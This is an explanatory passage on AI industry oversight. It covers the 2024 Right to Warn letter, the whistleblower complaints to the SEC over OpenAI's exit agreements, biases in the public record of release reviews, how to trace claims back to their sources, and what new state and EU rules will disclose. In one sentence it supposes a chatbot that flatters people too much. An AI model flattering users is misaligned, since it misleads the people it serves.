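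Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

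The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

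Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, which suggests that they didn't think the change in May had made it safe to speak.

Whistleblowers also filed complaints that June with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In a letter to its chair dated 1 July, they urged the SEC to investigate OpenAI's "prior NDAs" and review its current efforts, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that these non-disclosure agreements illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (*OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, carried by ABC News). The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the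 SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

### Why the public record is lopsided

As an invented example, suppose developers carry out 100 release reviews. In 20 cases, the review blocks or changes the launch, and in 10, somebody bypasses it. In the other 70, reviewers find nothing serious, the launch goes ahead as planned, and nobody writes about the review.

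An employee who sees a problem fixed in time has little reason to call a reporter, so only 10% of reviews that change a launch become public. A bypassed review angers staff and sometimes leads to a lawsuit, so 60% of those cases become public. The public record therefore shows 2 reviews that changed a launch and 6 that were bypassed. Reviews change launches twice as often as companies bypass them, but a reader of this record would think bypasses were three times as common.

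Anyone who knew the two percentages could calculate the total number of reviews of each kind by division, since 2 ÷ 0.10 is 20 and 6 ÷ 0.60 is 10. Nobody knows these percentages for real companies, and a wrong guess can change the total a great deal. If only 20% of bypassed reviews became public, the same 6 stories would imply 30 bypassed reviews instead of 10.

Company publicity can instead make reviews look more effective than they are. Suppose a developer's reviews succeed 20 times and are bypassed 10 times. The company announces 15 of the successes because customers and politicians like to hear about them, while strict exit agreements mean that only 2 of the bypassed reviews leak. The public record would then contain 15 successes and 2 failures, rather than 20 and 10. The distortion grows if the company also credits its reviewers with delays that had commercial causes.

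Much of what we know about OpenAI's launches between 2022 and 2024 comes from people who had left the company or fallen out with its leaders. Most of the evidence about the 2026 decisions on Mythos and Astra comes from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Some of the apparent improvement between the two periods may therefore reflect a change in sources.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. In July 2024 the Post, the Associated Press and Reuters all reported on the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC. Grassley's office had given copies to the first two. Grassley then cited the Post's reporting in a letter to Altman. A reader could easily count the three outlets and Grassley as four independent sources, although all relied on the same whistleblowers.

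"The OpenAI Files", a report by the watchdog groups the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, is also mostly a compilation. Nolan notes that media outlets had already published much of its information. Similarly, most accounts of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute trace back to Murati.

Readers can check most such claims in four steps. The exit agreements are a good example, because several outlets suggested that Altman had known about the equity terms after all.

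1. **Find the first statement.** Gizmodo, Business Insider and a blog post by Hasnain all took the story from a second Vox article, published on 22 May 2024. They count as one source.
2. **Ask how the speaker knew.** Vox cited unnamed former employees and leaked company documents. Documents can show what Altman signed but not whether he read it.
3. **Look for a document.** Vox published papers dated 10 April 2023, signed by Altman, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. They gave the company broad power over that equity. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling employees with vested units that they must sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".
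4. **Look for a denial, and check whether it later changed.** Altman said he hadn't known. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month before, and that the delay "is on me". A reversal can be especially informative, as when Microsoft reportedly confirmed using GPT-4 in India after denying it.

The terms in this case are beyond serious dispute, because there are documents and OpenAI admitted to the provision. Altman's denial is harder to believe than it was before the leak, though executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, since the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence.

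### What the new rules will reveal

Three American states now require the largest developers to publish some information about their reviews. Europe has a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host outside evaluators. These measures disclose much more about test results than about arguments inside a company.

| Measure | Test results | Internal dissent | The release decision |
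|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public summary by launch | Confidential reports to officials | General procedure only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public summary by launch | No provision | General procedure only |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Public summary by launch | Possibly, if an audit uncovers it | Whether the company followed its procedure |
| EU code of practice | Mainly to the regulator | Not routinely public | Reasons go to the regulator |
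| September 2026 pledge | Depends on evaluators' access | Depends on access to staff and messages | No known duty to publish |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time they release a new model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card. A developer that published its card as long after release as OpenAI did with GPT-4o would break this rule unless it had already published the summaries separately.

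Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also publish a framework that explains how they review risks "as part of the decision to deploy". The public therefore learns how a company is supposed to decide, but not who argued for delaying a launch or why the chief executive disagreed. If a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

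SB 53 also does little to correct the shortage of success stories. A developer must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to others, and giving it to outside evaluators doesn't count. The developer would not have to publish one for a model it cancels before release, like GPT-6.1 Astra. If employees use the model, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

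The whistleblower rules in SB 53 meet some of the demands in the Right to Warn letter. They protect staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. At OpenAI, a director reportedly learned of the India test because an employee stopped her after a meeting, so regular reports to the board would be an improvement.

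These protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and they apply to reports made to managers or officials, not to journalists. A tester who thought a chatbot flattered people too much would probably not qualify. The attorney general will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary of the reports each year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) nevertheless credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel.

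New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's wording on public reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is that developers must report accidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. New Yorkers will therefore see test summaries but get no new legal protection for voicing dissent.

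Illinois's AI safety law could make more information public. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that the auditor must explain each deviation, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that payment can't depend on the result.

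An audit of this kind might expose a skipped review, because skipping a step the framework requires would be a deviation. It would be less likely to expose an overruled review, because the auditor could find the company fully compliant if the framework allows the chief executive to reject the reviewers' advice.

The Illinois law also shows why the original document is worth reading. California's SB 53 already includes an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these parts of the Illinois law as going beyond California's rules.

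Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, including evaluation results and their reasons for going ahead with the model. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore learn why a company launched a model, while everyone else has to rely on the system card.

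The September pledge could help uncover internal dissent if evaluators can question staff and read what they wrote at the time. Under the arrangement OpenAI announced in November, assessors apparently can't read internal messages, so they would learn of an objection only if someone told them or OpenAI had recorded it in a document they could see.
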